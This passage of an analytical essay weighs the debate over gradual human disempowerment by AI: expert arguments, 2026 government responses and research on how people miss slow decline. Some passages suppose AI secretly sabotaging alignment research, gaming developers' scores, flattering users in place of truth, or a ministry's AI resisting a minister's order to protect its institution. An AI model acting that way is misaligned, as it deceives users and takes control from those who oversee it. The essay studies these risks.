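Davidson finds it hardest to believe that political leaders and the heads of AI companies would lose power. Only a few dozen people control the leading countries and companies. If alignment is solved, these leaders can have truthful, superintelligent advisers warn them if they are about to lose control. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

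Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people control these organizations even now. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them. He expects governments to align their AI with the institution's interests, so officials would approve whatever the AI proposed. The alternative, aligning it with one person such as the president, would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight this. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the problem coming and change the AI's goals.

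Kulveit's example was the British monarchy, since officials do many things in the name of a king who has little say in them. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I of England, who tried to rule against Parliament, and Louis XVI of France were both beheaded, and James II lost his throne. Later British kings peacefully gave up most of their remaining power, but they knew what had happened to the others. The example therefore shows that formal and real power can separate, but it is weak evidence that rulers would let this happen without a struggle.

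### Asking AI for advice

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had raised a similar objection soon after the paper appeared. If developers can align each AI system with a particular person or group at almost no extra cost, Greenblatt expects people to ask these systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or government. If the answer for one option is that all humans would lose power, he expects people to choose another. They don't have to cooperate, because shareholders, board members and ministers would each act on the warning to protect their own positions. Greenblatt thinks many other people could be deluded, and he worries about small groups using AI to seize power.

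This argument draws on Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption." Under this assumption, people with equally capable aligned AI could copy any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, so they should keep roughly the share of influence they started with.

Steven Byrnes was unsure that people would ask AIs for advice or take it. His example was Hugo Chávez, who could have consulted the best economists and been told that price controls would hurt Venezuela. Chávez didn't ask, or didn't listen, or wanted something else, and Byrnes saw no obvious reason why a leader like this would make better use of an AI adviser. But Chávez's mistake mainly hurt other people, while Greenblatt's argument concerns advice about how to stay in power, which leaders have more reason to follow.

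It may also matter how many people follow good advice. One commenter reasoned that if only 1% did, human influence over the future might fall a hundredfold, but only once, and the 1% would keep their share. A reply pointed out that solving some problems requires nearly everyone to take part. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI negotiate a treaty to stop a race to cut safety measures, and the other half refuse, the race continues.

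This was Duvenaud's main answer to Greenblatt. He isn't certain that even fully aligned representatives could solve such problems, and says the crux for him is whether the problems become easier or harder "as everyone gets smarter together." Skilled AI diplomats might end an arms race, but they might also compete to make binding threats first. The side with the weaker diplomats might refuse any complicated agreement for fear of a trick.

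Another defender imagined two teams of humans and AI. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. The defender expects that to be Team A, whose humans would no longer be in charge.

Greenblatt replied that if alignment is solved, Team B's AI can pursue power in exactly the same way and let the humans decide later how to use it. Keeping them alive would cost little, since feeding everyone on Earth takes about 1% of world output today.

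If alignment isn't solved, Team B does lose ground by working on safety. Greenblatt supposed that it could start anywhere from three months behind Team A to three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and that it then spends a month on safety research with a 50% chance of success. Team B now finishes first only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a 2/6 chance. Its chance of both finishing first and succeeding at the research is therefore 1/6, compared with a 1/2 chance of winning if it hadn't needed the extra month. Greenblatt accepted that this is a serious loss but classed it as a failure to align AI, not as gradual disempowerment.

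### Partly aligned AI

Greenblatt's answer raises the question of what "aligned" means. Kulveit says his argument still holds if AI does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. It fails only under a much more demanding definition, such as AI doing what humanity would want after ideal reflection. Davidson replied that even under Kulveit's weaker definition, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI, so their disagreement isn't only about the definition. The demanding definition would make Davidson's claim nearly true by definition, because any bad outcome for humanity would count as misalignment.

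Davidson thinks the story is most distinctive when AI remains somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. He doubts this would last. While the slow failure unfolded over years, companies would have millions of superintelligent systems working on alignment, thinking more than 100 times as fast as humans. If the systems were aligned well enough to make some progress, they would produce better-aligned successors, which would make still more. If they made little progress because they were secretly sabotaging the research, the danger would be the familiar risk of power-seeking AI.

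Davidson points out a possibility between these cases, in which a system might do whatever earns a good score from its developers without caring whether it solves the problem, and without trying to hide this. He thinks people would probably notice, but allows that they might not fix it. Christiano's account gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, because alignment research, like helping Bob decide about Alice, often gives no quick result.

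A commenter explaining Kulveit's view added that AI might look perfectly aligned in every available test and go wrong only over long periods. Another replied that steady progress in alignment could still be fast, perhaps taking only months or a few years.

Companies might not use even a complete solution. One of the paper's authors expects safer systems to be substantially less capable or more expensive, so companies under competitive pressure would choose less safe ones. Davidson's argument about AI researchers is a reason to expect that someone will find a solution, but it doesn't show that companies will adopt it.

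### Davidson's own version of the story

After criticizing the paper for being too abstract, Davidson tried to write a more convincing story. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival parts of the world, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their systems. The AI is misaligned but doesn't seek power, and people who use it freely get ahead of those who don't.

People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. They decide it is fine for AI to spend part of the economy on its own goals, even ones they consider worthless, and they prefer assistants that play down what humanity is losing. Those who object use less AI, so their share of wealth shrinks. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent systems that keep more than 99% of what they produce for their own purposes.

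There are hundreds of leaders and their own lives aren't in danger, so they don't stop this. They also can't verify one another's promises. A country's AI would have to inspect all of a rival AI's training data and code to confirm that it would keep an agreement, and the rival country won't allow the inspection because the inspecting AI might pass on its secrets.

Davidson then tried to tell a version of the story in which alignment is solved. Companies could sell truthful AI but sell flattering AI instead because customers like it better, and the companies come to believe their products are honest. Nobody with power gets a clear warning. The few people who insist on truthful AI control less than 1% of the world's wealth and are outvoted on how to use the rest.

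He found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Companies could also keep truthful systems for their own use. Both versions include cultural change, but he noted that radical change often happens because an older generation dies, which he doesn't expect in this future. A commenter replied that most old people lose their influence well before they die.

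### Whether losing control would be bad

Davidson also thinks the paper assumes too readily that handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and if AI is well aligned, leaving important decisions to humans could be like leaving them to a ten-year-old. Handing decisions to such an AI could even increase people's control, if control means reliably getting what they aim for.

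Matthew Barnett, who cowrote the criticism of unfalsifiable doom stories, went further in January 2025, arguing that a peaceful shift of power to AI could be good even if AI has goals different from ours. His example was the aristocracy, which lost influence in the Industrial Revolution, though individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off and most other people gained. He added that AI systems may also have interests that matter morally. Like Hanson, he compared humans to retirees whose property the law protects. Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat.

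Duvenaud answered a similar argument by saying that any takeover becomes desirable if people change their values to favor whoever wins. He wanted to know whether the winners would care about humans. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined people calling it irresponsible to keep humans alive when the same resources could support perhaps millions of virtual beings who seem more sympathetic and morally superior. This is a problem for Barnett, because the moral case for letting humans keep so much property weakens as the interests of AI systems count for more. Barnett's argument is also about how bad the outcome would be, and gives no reason to think it won't happen.

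### Facts and categories

Part of this dispute is about how to classify risks. If most citizens lose their influence while officials and owners of capital keep theirs, Davidson calls the result power concentration, but many supporters of the paper would call it gradual disempowerment. One commenter put the probability of something like gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration at about 40%. That figure can't be compared with Davidson's ten-to-one guess, because his guess treats the two as separate outcomes.

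The choice of category affects what people do about the risk. Davidson grants that gradual disempowerment is a new way for power to become concentrated, because the elite can gain power just by letting markets, competition and cultural change continue. Safeguards against coups wouldn't prevent this. Sienicki and Sienicki add that concentrated power doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. The claim that economic, political and cultural losses reinforce one another is meant to explain this.

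But the two sides also predict different outcomes. Suppose a finance ministry's AI runs the tax system, and the minister orders a reform that would halve the ministry's budget. Davidson and Greenblatt would expect the AI to carry out the order, because ministers would have made sure it answered to them. Kulveit would expect that the AI would protect the ministry, or that the minister would never give that order. If the AI resisted, Davidson could call it misaligned and Kulveit could call it aligned with the institution, but the minister would have lost control either way.

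Davidson makes the stronger argument about the people at the top. Kulveit and colleagues give a much fuller explanation of why ordinary citizens could lose their influence than of why presidents and company heads would lose theirs. The case for a separate risk to all of humanity is therefore strongest if AI remains partly misaligned, or if competition makes even well-advised leaders give up control.

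## Whether slowness gives societies time to adapt

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson also suggests leaving most work on gradual disempowerment for later. Davidson argues that it would take years, so people could study it as it happened and, with help from powerful AI, respond more effectively than they could today. If it threatened everyone, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it. By contrast, if an AI system or a small group were about to seize power, people might not realize it until too late, and whoever was seizing power would fight any resistance.

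Davidson's advice assumes that people who understand a problem will act on it. But in the scenario he wrote to make gradual disempowerment more convincing, which isn't a forecast, people have the information in time and still don't fix the problem. Rigorous studies show that many people rely on AI systems with poorer judgment about what is true, and the users ignore the studies. People say they don't care what happens 20 years from now. Developers do less research into what humans are losing, because the findings would make them look bad.

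### Many points of control

The normal technology thesis gives a more general reason to expect enough time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They see four stages between a new capability and its effects on society: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, some people start using the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides for a talk (*AI as Normal Technology*) illustrate these stages, in order, with large language models, an AI code editor, individuals who create simple apps with AI, and extreme personalization.

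People can intervene at each stage. A hospital can decline to buy a diagnostic system, a regulator can demand trials, and a court can hold the maker liable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends this argument to AI that improves itself, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it. For example, a diagnostic system can't get a license to prescribe drugs by rewriting its own code.

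There is good evidence that adoption takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. They also report that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, nearly a year after the first ones came out. Use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. So habits can change slowly for a year and then quickly once a company changes a product people already use.

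More recent figures also suggest a gradual spread. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that 25.0% of American business establishments use AI, up 0.4 percentage points from the previous reading. The share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Growth has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees. Overall use was 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

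These figures don't measure how much a business relies on AI. An office where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts. The figures also can't show a long trend, because the bureau broadened its question in November 2025.

Slow institutions are also slow to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the enormous costs of this are now apparent. They use the example to show how hard it is for institutions to adopt new technology, but it also shows that a known and expensive problem can go unfixed for decades. A ministry that takes ten years to adopt an AI system could take as long to replace it. The problem is worse when publishers and software companies adopt AI quickly and the legislature that has to regulate them is as slow as the ministry.

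*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first. It argues that this doesn't make AI normal, because the slow pace reflects the institutions adopting AI and not what AI can do. One of its examples is chess. Garry Kasparov, who lost to a computer in 1997, argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. According to the reply, the human had become useless by about 2013.

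A point of control could lose its value in the same way. Suppose an official can overrule an AI system that decides benefit claims. If the system improves until her corrections usually make the decisions worse, she will stop correcting it, even though she keeps her job and legal powers. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess unusual because speed gives computers such a large advantage there. Benefit claims also involve choices about what is fair, which faster calculation cannot settle. The official may still need help to notice when the system is making those choices for her.

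Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect people to predict the harms. AI companions and the delusions some chatbot users develop surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections didn't happen. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecast the next five years of the technology very accurately but was mostly wrong about its social effects. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, the ability to react quickly to harms nobody foresaw. They had emphasized it as a defense against catastrophes, and later wrote that they should have made clearer that it also matters for more diffuse risks. But if people can't foresee a harm, most of the response has to come after the harm is visible.

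### Conflict and backlash

Jedlička thinks people will react more strongly than gradual scenarios assume. He argues that these scenarios leave out negative feedback, in which a growing trend provokes a growing response that slows it. For example, more layoffs could lead to more strikes, which could make companies automate less.

He attributes this gap to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust. He prefers the metaphor, taken from a history of military technology, that an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

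Jedlička's examples of resistance begin with the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834, in which rioters destroyed threshing machines. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier workers. He imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people who have lost jobs or freedom because of it.

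These reactions depend on what people believe as well as on what AI does. A false rumor can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Similarly, Jedlička thinks whom the public blames for a company's layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people react to the expected arrival of superhuman AI strongly enough to redirect its development. This could happen before such AI exists, so a prediction of disempowerment might provoke people into preventing it.

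Countries also differ in how they can respond to AI. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's labor protections and social security may help it absorb job losses, and that the Chinese Communist Party can control AI deployment more tightly than American authorities can. All of humanity would be permanently disempowered only if this happened under each of these systems. People could also compare the results of different policies and copy what works.

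The criticism applies much less to Christiano, whose Part I includes better measures, bans on particular abuses and popular pressure for reform. He expects these to fail eventually, so pointing out that people will resist doesn't answer his argument. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that an uprising can strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it.

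He also warns against survivorship bias, or judging a danger only by the cases people survived. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but he sees no assurance that they will escape when AI is cleverer than they are. His argument makes a smooth, unopposed decline less plausible, but it gives weaker support for the idea that the opposition would win.

### Response time

Suppose a harm caused by AI is now at 5% of the most a country can tolerate, and a response started today will take effect in four years. If the harm doubles every year, it will be at 80% of that limit when the response takes effect, so the response will arrive in time. If it doubles every six months, it will be at almost 13 times the limit by then.

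| Time until the response takes effect | Harm doubles every year | Harm doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20% | 80% |
| 3 years | 40% | 320% |
| 4 years | 80% | 1,280% |
| 5 years | 160% | 5,120% |

A harm that starts at 5% of the tolerable level reaches that level after about 4.3 doublings, since 2 to the power 4.3 is roughly 20. Society therefore has about four years and four months to respond if the harm doubles every year, and about two years and two months if it doubles every six months. A harm that takes years to become serious can still grow too fast for a legislature to respond in time, so "slow" has to mean slow relative to the response.

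A late start also matters. If people begin to respond only when the harm has reached 10%, the four-year response comes too late even if the harm doubles yearly, because the harm will have reached 160% by the time the response is finished. Whether people would notice a decline that early is uncertain.

The example also shows that Davidson needs AI to shorten the whole response, including the parts that depend on people agreeing with one another. Suppose that two of the four years go to investigating the harm and drafting a law, and the other two to waiting for an election and putting the law into practice. AI might halve the time for investigation and drafting, but it can't bring the election forward. The response then takes three years, and a harm that doubles every six months still reaches 320%.

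AI development has been speeding up. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's internal work. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that faster progress in a laboratory doesn't make the effects on society equally fast. That reply is reasonable as long as the stages between the laboratory and society remain slow.

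The percentages are invented, and real harms need not keep doubling. A harm that grew by five percentage points a year would reach only 25% in four years. A harm may also exceed the tolerable level only temporarily, if people can still repair the damage afterward. Christiano and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a harm that reduces people's ability to respond, so the response takes longer as the harm grows. A response that takes five years instead of four fails even when the harm doubles yearly.

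### Why a response could weaken

Competition is one reason to expect societies to delay adapting, since companies and countries that hold back fall behind. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May over fears that the order could harm American competitiveness. The final version cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

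Trump said he didn't want to do anything that was "going to get in the way of that lead," according to GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*. Competition weakened the government's response but didn't prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one part of society to weaken defenses in others that might otherwise have worked. Suppose a company uses AI to automate work, and wages fall. Strikes become less effective, and unions with fewer paid members have less to spend on candidates who promise to protect workers, while the company has more. If voters also get most of their news from the company's AI, they may hear less about these losses.

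The 2026 US midterm elections provide some evidence against this, at least for now. In *The AI Factions* (2026), Gage puts spending by political groups on the AI industry's side at $27.9 million, compared with $44.4 million by groups that favor AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds. Hashim writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's largest network lost the only competitive race it entered. But Kulveit and colleagues expect the defenses to weaken as the economy stops needing human work. The 2026 election can't test that prediction, because nearly all the voters still lived in an economy that needed human work.

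A society that delays changing a technology can eventually come to depend on it too much to change it easily. Jedlička uses railways to show that political decisions can set a technology's course. Britain settled a dispute over track width by law in 1846, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty incompatible ones. Defenders of the slow-failure stories can add that such a decision is much harder to change after thousands of miles of track are in place.

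The American economy already relies on building for AI. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that construction jobs exposed to data centers have risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the wider trend in construction. Investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of US economic output. Total employment fell slightly in November 2026, while work connected with data centers kept growing. Irwin and colleagues report that technology stocks had dropped after the election because investors feared slower construction. A government that wants to restrict data centers now has to consider these jobs and savings. It can still impose the restrictions, so this isn't lock-in yet, but changing course has become harder.

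### The responses of 2026

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is mostly about cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which are powerful enough to qualify. Developers may then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorize a mandatory licensing system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an "emerging attack vector."

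Ten days after Trump signed it, the government went much further and directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government used export controls and cited security concerns. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 less than three weeks later, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

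In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration had not published its framework. The episode shows that a government can interrupt the use of a leading AI model within days if it already has the legal power and regards the danger as immediate.

Congress has discussed similar measures. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee supports a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue." After the midterms, Hashim expected Congress to pass a law with tough safety standards, mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models.

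All of these measures are designed mainly for sudden harm from a particular model. A kill switch is useful if one system starts attacking computer networks, but much less so if thousands of systems are doing what their owners want and a country can't run its tax offices without them. Testing before release can find a dangerous ability in one model, but it can't show what will happen to wages or elections after twenty years of using models that all passed.

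Voters paid more attention to slower harms. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centers, and the safety of children who spend increasing time with chatbots. Almost four years after ChatGPT's release, these problems had only become campaign issues, so the four-year response in the example isn't especially pessimistic. The firm expected hearings and subpoenas in the new Congress.

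Hashim judged that AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Gage cited an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Both can be right, because many of those voters might have chosen the same party anyway.

The campaign on jobs also fits Jedlička's point about beliefs. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May, but for only 1,265 in October, the month before the vote. These counts omit jobs that companies stop filling, so voters weren't necessarily wrong to worry.

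The clearest action was on data centers, where voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Gage. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans on new data centers could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. More construction led to more opposition, which may now slow construction. This is the kind of negative feedback that Jedlička finds missing from the scenarios.

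It is a strong response to a slow, visible harm, but it deals more with land and electricity than with control over society. Companies can build elsewhere, and a town that keeps out a data center can still have a police department or benefits office that depends on AI. Congress may also struggle to agree on anything broader. Irwin and colleagues expect the winning Democrats to split because they are so different from one another.

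Irwin and colleagues think AI was also connected to a general sense that the government serves the wealthy instead of the people. That sense comes closest to the concern in the slow-failure stories, which none of these measures addresses directly. A law aimed at gradual disempowerment might require agencies to keep enough trained staff to replace an AI system, or prepare for a time when taxes on wages provide much less of the government's revenue. Lawmakers have time to pass such laws while governments still need workers and taxpayers, but they are under less pressure to do so because the harm has barely begun.

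## Whether people notice slow decline

A society can't respond to a slow harm until enough people notice it. Biologists today reject the popular story used to illustrate the failure to notice, in which a frog jumps out of hot water but stays in a slowly warming pot until it boils. A few nineteenth-century experimenters did report that frogs stayed put when the water warmed extremely slowly. However, *Heat-Induced Hatching*, a study of treefrog embryos, cites earlier work on young bullfrogs which found that, as long as they weren't dehydrated, the temperature at which they chose to leave didn't correlate with how fast they were warming.

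Those frogs reacted to the temperature itself, but people usually judge their society against what they are used to, and that standard can change.

### Two ways to lose the starting point

In 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described one way a slow decline can go unnoticed, which he called "shifting baselines." Each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks it first knew as normal and measured later losses from there. Stocks were smaller when the next generation started, and that generation took the smaller stocks as normal. This can happen without anyone forgetting, because the people who remember the earlier abundance retire and die.

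People can also miss a decline within a single lifetime. In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, the geographer Jared Diamond describes "creeping normalcy," in which a slow trend is hard to see among large ups and downs. Each year is only slightly worse than the last, so people's idea of normal shifts too, and decades may pass before someone realizes how much better things used to be. Diamond developed the argument in his 2005 book *Collapse*.

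His example is a climate that warms by 0.17 degrees a year while successive summers differ by one to five degrees. If those differences have a standard deviation of about 3.3 degrees, which is consistent with his range, a summer has only about a 52% chance of being warmer than the one before, so someone who compares each summer with the last will find almost as many cooler ones as warmer ones. A summer has about a 94% chance of being warmer than one 30 years earlier, but only a person with a good memory or a temperature record can make that comparison.

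### Fishers and birdwatchers

In 2005 Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published a survey of 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. The old fishers listed five times as many depleted species as the young ones, and four times as many fishing sites that were no longer productive. On their best day, the old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as the young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common, although people who had caught them were still alive.

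Other fisheries show the same pattern. In Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, 73% of older beach-seine fishers recognized one shark species as overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*.

But fishers sometimes do notice a decline. *What can be learned from fishers' perceptions for fishery management planning?* reports that in one set of interviews on the island of Sainte-Marie in Madagascar, 93% of the men and all of the women said fish had become less abundant. Many of the men could also name species that had disappeared.

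These surveys rely on memory, which is a weakness when the question is whether people remember accurately. In 2009 Sarah Papworth and colleagues argued that researchers should speak of shifting baselines only if the environment has changed and people's reports fit the independent data. They compared what people in an English village said about local birds with records of bird numbers. They found signs of both generational amnesia, in which younger people don't know about past conditions, and personal amnesia, in which people forget conditions they lived through. Eleven years later, *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, which used large online questionnaires about ten British bird species, also found the effect but described earlier empirical evidence as scarce.

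### How quickly odd weather becomes normal

The best evidence on speed comes from Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*. They collected 2.18 billion tweets sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, counted those about the weather in each county and week, and compared each week's temperature with the local average for that week in 1981–1990. Some counties had warmed more than others since then, so they could test whether an unusual week attracted less comment in places that had recently had several like it.

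In cold conditions, a week 3°C below the old average at first prompted extra tweets about the weather, but the effect disappeared after a county had such weeks more than five years in a row. Comment on hot, humid weeks faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier.

Moore and colleagues then checked whether people had adapted. They measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather and found that extreme temperatures still made it worse after five to ten years of exposure, even though people had stopped remarking on those temperatures.

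A moving baseline can hide most of a long decline. Suppose the share of wrong benefit decisions that people manage to get corrected is stable for decades, then falls by one percentage point a year. Residents compare the present share with its simple average from two to eight years ago.

| Years since the decline began | Actual fall | Fall as residents perceive it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 points | 4.1 points |
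| 10 | 10 points | 5 points |
| 20 | 20 points | 5 points |
| 50 | 50 points | 5 points |

After eight years the perceived fall stops growing, because the baseline is falling as fast as the service. Residents can tell how quickly the service is getting worse but not how far it has already fallen. Moore and colleagues found something similar when they applied their estimated baseline to high-emissions climate projections. American temperatures rise enormously by 2100 compared with 1981–2010, but they stay only slightly above normal compared with the moving baseline, and 26% of years seem cooler than expected.

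A drop in tweets doesn't prove that people are unaware, though. People may stop mentioning the heat because everyone already knows about it, and they also learn about climate change from scientists. Moore and colleagues add that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures.

Even abrupt changes may not affect people's views much. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* analyzed a survey of 1,605 people about the weather in 2022. Each additional record-breaking day raised their rating of excessive daytime heat by less than 0.01 on a five-point scale, and record days had no detectable effect on belief in climate change.

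### Declines that didn't happen

People also report declines that the available evidence doesn't show. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) gathered 177 survey questions about whether other people's morality had changed, put to a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said it had declined. Respondents were as likely to say so in 1949 as in 2019. Most respondents also reported a decline on 86% of 58 similar questions asked in 59 other countries.

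If people had been growing less kind and honest for 70 years, survey answers about current behavior should have become more negative. Mastroianni and Gilbert looked at 107 questions about such behavior, including whether respondents had been treated with respect the day before. Pollsters asked almost 4.5 million Americans these questions between 1965 and 2020, repeating each question after at least ten years. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers. If the surveys were evenly spaced, 0.3% corresponds to a total shift of about 0.19 standard deviations over the period a question covers. By comparison, people asked in 2020 to rate the morality of others in 2000 and 2020 reported a fall of about 0.7 standard deviations.

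Shifting baselines could undermine this result. If standards fall along with behavior, people will keep giving the same answers while the behavior gets worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert raise this problem themselves, noting that drivers in Los Angeles might have called traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022. They answer that most of the questions concern specific acts, such as letting a stranger go ahead in line or being mugged in the past year, whose meaning is unlikely to have changed. They also cite laboratory games in which players can cooperate or betray each other. Cooperation in these games rose between 1956 and 2017, although most people believe it fell.

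Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the illusion arises because people hear a lot of bad news about strangers, which makes the present look bad, and because bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look good. If so, the illusion should shrink when people judge acquaintances or a time before they were born. Both predictions held. Participants thought that the individuals they knew had become slightly better since 2005. On a seven-point scale, they rated people in general at 5.05 for 40 years before their own birth, 5.13 for the year of their birth and 4.27 for 2021, so they believed that the decline had started at about the time they were born. Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that these results make their explanation plausible but don't show that the two effects caused the illusion.

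The illusion also complicates the fishing studies. Older people in the morality surveys, like the older fishers, reported a larger total decline than younger people because they were judging a longer period. A gap between old and young is therefore poor evidence of an actual decline. Other evidence shows that fish populations in the Gulf of California fell, so the old fishers were right about the direction. Their memories are a less reliable guide to the size of the fall, since people may remember the best day of a long career as better than it was.

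### Calm and alarm as evidence

Both kinds of error make public opinion a poor guide to whether people are losing control of their institutions. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the public would be alarmed if a slow failure were under way, and a 50% chance if it weren't. A reader who gives the story a 20% chance should raise that to about 23% if the public is alarmed, and lower it only to about 17% if the public is calm.

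A critic therefore can't treat contented voters as strong evidence that all is well. A defender also gets little support from the feeling, which Irwin and colleagues noticed around the 2026 midterms, that the government serves the wealthy instead of the people. That feeling may be accurate, but complaints about a lost better past are common in every decade with surveys. A defender who counts the complaints as confirmation and attributes calm to shifted baselines has made the claim impossible to disprove. A critic who dismisses every complaint as nostalgia and trusts only the calm makes the same mistake.

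Mastroianni and Gilbert studied how people judge kindness and honesty, and people may be better or worse at judging political influence. Some of their results suggest that specific judgments are more reliable than general ones. Many respondents who saw general decline also recognized particular improvements, and 59% said the treatment of African Americans had got better. The fishers of Sainte-Marie were also describing something specific, which they handled every day. A claimant who has tried twice to get a benefit decision reversed, ten years apart, knows something about how responsive officials are that a voter with a general sense of decline doesn't.

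Inaction is an even worse guide than opinion to whether people have noticed a decline. Diamond thinks perhaps the most common failure is not trying to solve a problem that people have already noticed. Until 1971, mining companies in Montana typically dumped toxic waste into rivers and ponds because no state law required them to clean up. The companies made large and certain profits, while the costs were spread thinly across everyone else. People who put up with a badly run tax office may likewise have noticed how bad it is.

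### Fixed records

Recent summers don't change the earlier readings in a thermometer log kept since 1981, so the log can reveal a decline that people have forgotten or show that one they imagine didn't happen. In Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*, a researcher warns that time can warp memories of past conditions and that "nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring." The monitoring has to start before the decline does, use the same definitions throughout, and be independent. Washington's crime figures were also a continuous record, but the police who produced them had reasons to want them low.

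How a record is presented also affects what people conclude from it. In Princeton, New Jersey, an undergraduate learned from older residents and newspaper archives that skating on the local lake had declined sharply over a century. *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes the experiment this led to, in which participants saw a graph of a fictional town's winters that showed either the temperature each year or only whether the lake had frozen. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two graphs.

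*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports results from 799 participants. Those who saw the yes-or-no graph rated climate change's effect on the town 0.40 standard deviations higher than those who saw temperatures (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). The average person in the yes-or-no group gave a higher rating than about two-thirds of the temperature group. The yes-or-no group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures.

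Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggest why. The yes-or-no graph created an illusion of a sudden shift, and viewers tended to agree on when it had happened. The format can make a slow trend harder to ignore, but partly by showing people a break that isn't in the data. A chart of whether parliament overruled a ministry in each year could have the same effect, so it would help to show readers the underlying numbers too.

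### Whether five years is slow enough

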